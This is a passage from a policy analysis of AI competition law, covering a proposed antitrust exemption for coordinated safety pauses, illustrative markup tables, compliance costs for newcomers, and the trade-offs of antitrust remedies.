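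Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The idea became much more contentious in September, when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulations and an exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the regulations would protect them from new competitors. The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The EU's top competition official argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

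Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many welcomed guidance or business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because officials would then have to consider every other social goal that companies put forward. Just Security objects that business review letters often take months. The agencies could largely address this by promising to respond to safety plans within a few weeks.

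### Why market power makes an exemption riskier

A group of competitors gains little by restricting output if customers can buy elsewhere. The pricing formula from Zhang and colleagues can show how much the group's size matters. Suppose λ, which measures how readily customers switch between models, is 3, and ε, which measures how readily they cut usage, is 1.

| Who sets the price | Share of the market | Most profitable markup |
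|---|---|---|
| One small developer | 5% | 1.35 |
| Two small developers acting together | 10% | 1.37 |
| The largest developer alone | 34% | 1.51 |
| The four largest acting together | 81% | 2.75 |

Small developers that misused an exemption could hardly raise their prices, but the four largest could raise theirs a great deal. The four largest could gain even without discussing prices, because a pause keeps existing models on sale for longer. For example, the invented firm's expensive model becomes profitable if it stays on sale for two years instead of one.

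Developers outside the agreement limit this gain. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified, according to Just Security, that foreign models were four to six months behind American ones. If only American companies paused for a year, customers would have other suppliers, but those suppliers would be building models with the abilities that prompted the pause. A pause that every capable developer joins would do the most for safety, but it would also harm customers most if safety were only a pretext.

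An exemption is therefore safest when it covers narrow risks for a fixed period and lets an outside evaluator decide when a pause starts and stops. Congress could also order the pause directly. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a law requiring them to stop at a defined danger level are not conspiring. An order would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

### Do safety rules keep newcomers out?

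Other bills before Congress would regulate AI directly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. One would require incident reports and outside audits. These measures are mostly about safety, but compliance costs could affect competition.

Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year, whatever a company's size. That is 10 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but less than 0.1 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of sales. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) notes that the largest companies already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers don't. Amodei answered in Fortune (2026) that the effect depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to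 propose rules that slow down the leading companies.

A House draft described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. This would protect small companies but also exempt a well-funded newcomer with a dangerous model and few customers. $50 million is only 5 percent of the $1 billion that Goldstein and Salib estimate for a training run. A slow or unpredictable approval process would probably do more to deter a company trying to reach the frontier, because a few months' delay can use up most of a new model's lead. Legislators could reduce that harm by setting deadlines for officials and basing the threshold on tested abilities.

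### Acting before the evidence is complete

The table shows what happens if an authority acts on the wrong reading of the profits.

| Instrument | Authority assumes rents, but they are returns | Authority assumes returns, but they are rents |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | Developers duplicate costs, and a weak one may close anyway | Prices rise and customers lose an independent developer |
| Exclusion cases | Some long contracts that finance investment become harder to sign | Rivals remain shut out |
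| Regulated access to models | Models earn for a shorter time, so fewer get built | Rivals take longer to catch up |
| Regulated access to compute | Suppliers build less during a shortage | Newcomers can't get chips on fair terms |
| Price caps | Developers can't afford the next model | Customers keep overpaying |
| Break-up | Both halves may lose money | Customers miss a price cut and a possible source of new ideas |
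| Excess-profit tax | Developers drop models that were barely worth building | Shareholders keep the rent |
| Exemption for joint delays | The authority refuses, and a useful pause may not happen | The authority agrees, and a cartel may hide behind it |

Price caps and break-ups do the most damage in the first column and are hard to reverse. Merger control is safer because an authority can allow a merger later but can hardly undo one after the companies have combined their staff and models.

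Some measures are worth taking under both readings. Authorities can prohibit clauses that stop customers or cloud companies from dealing with a rival. They can also encourage common technical standards that make it easier to move software from one model to another, as *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* proposes. These standards will reduce any rents developers earn from customers who can't leave, without anyone having to calculate a cost. Developers earning returns on good models will keep most of their customers.

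Developers should also report training and serving costs separately, all using the same rule to divide the cost of chips used for both. The FTC can order companies to file special reports without accusing them of breaking the law, and it used this power to study the cloud partnerships. In the 1970s it made hundreds of large manufacturers report their costs and profits for each line of business. A similar program for AI could also cover how soon companies replace their chips and what they pay for computing at short notice. The FTC should publish the figures only after a delay, because a handful of developers that knew one another's current serving costs would find it easier to keep prices high.
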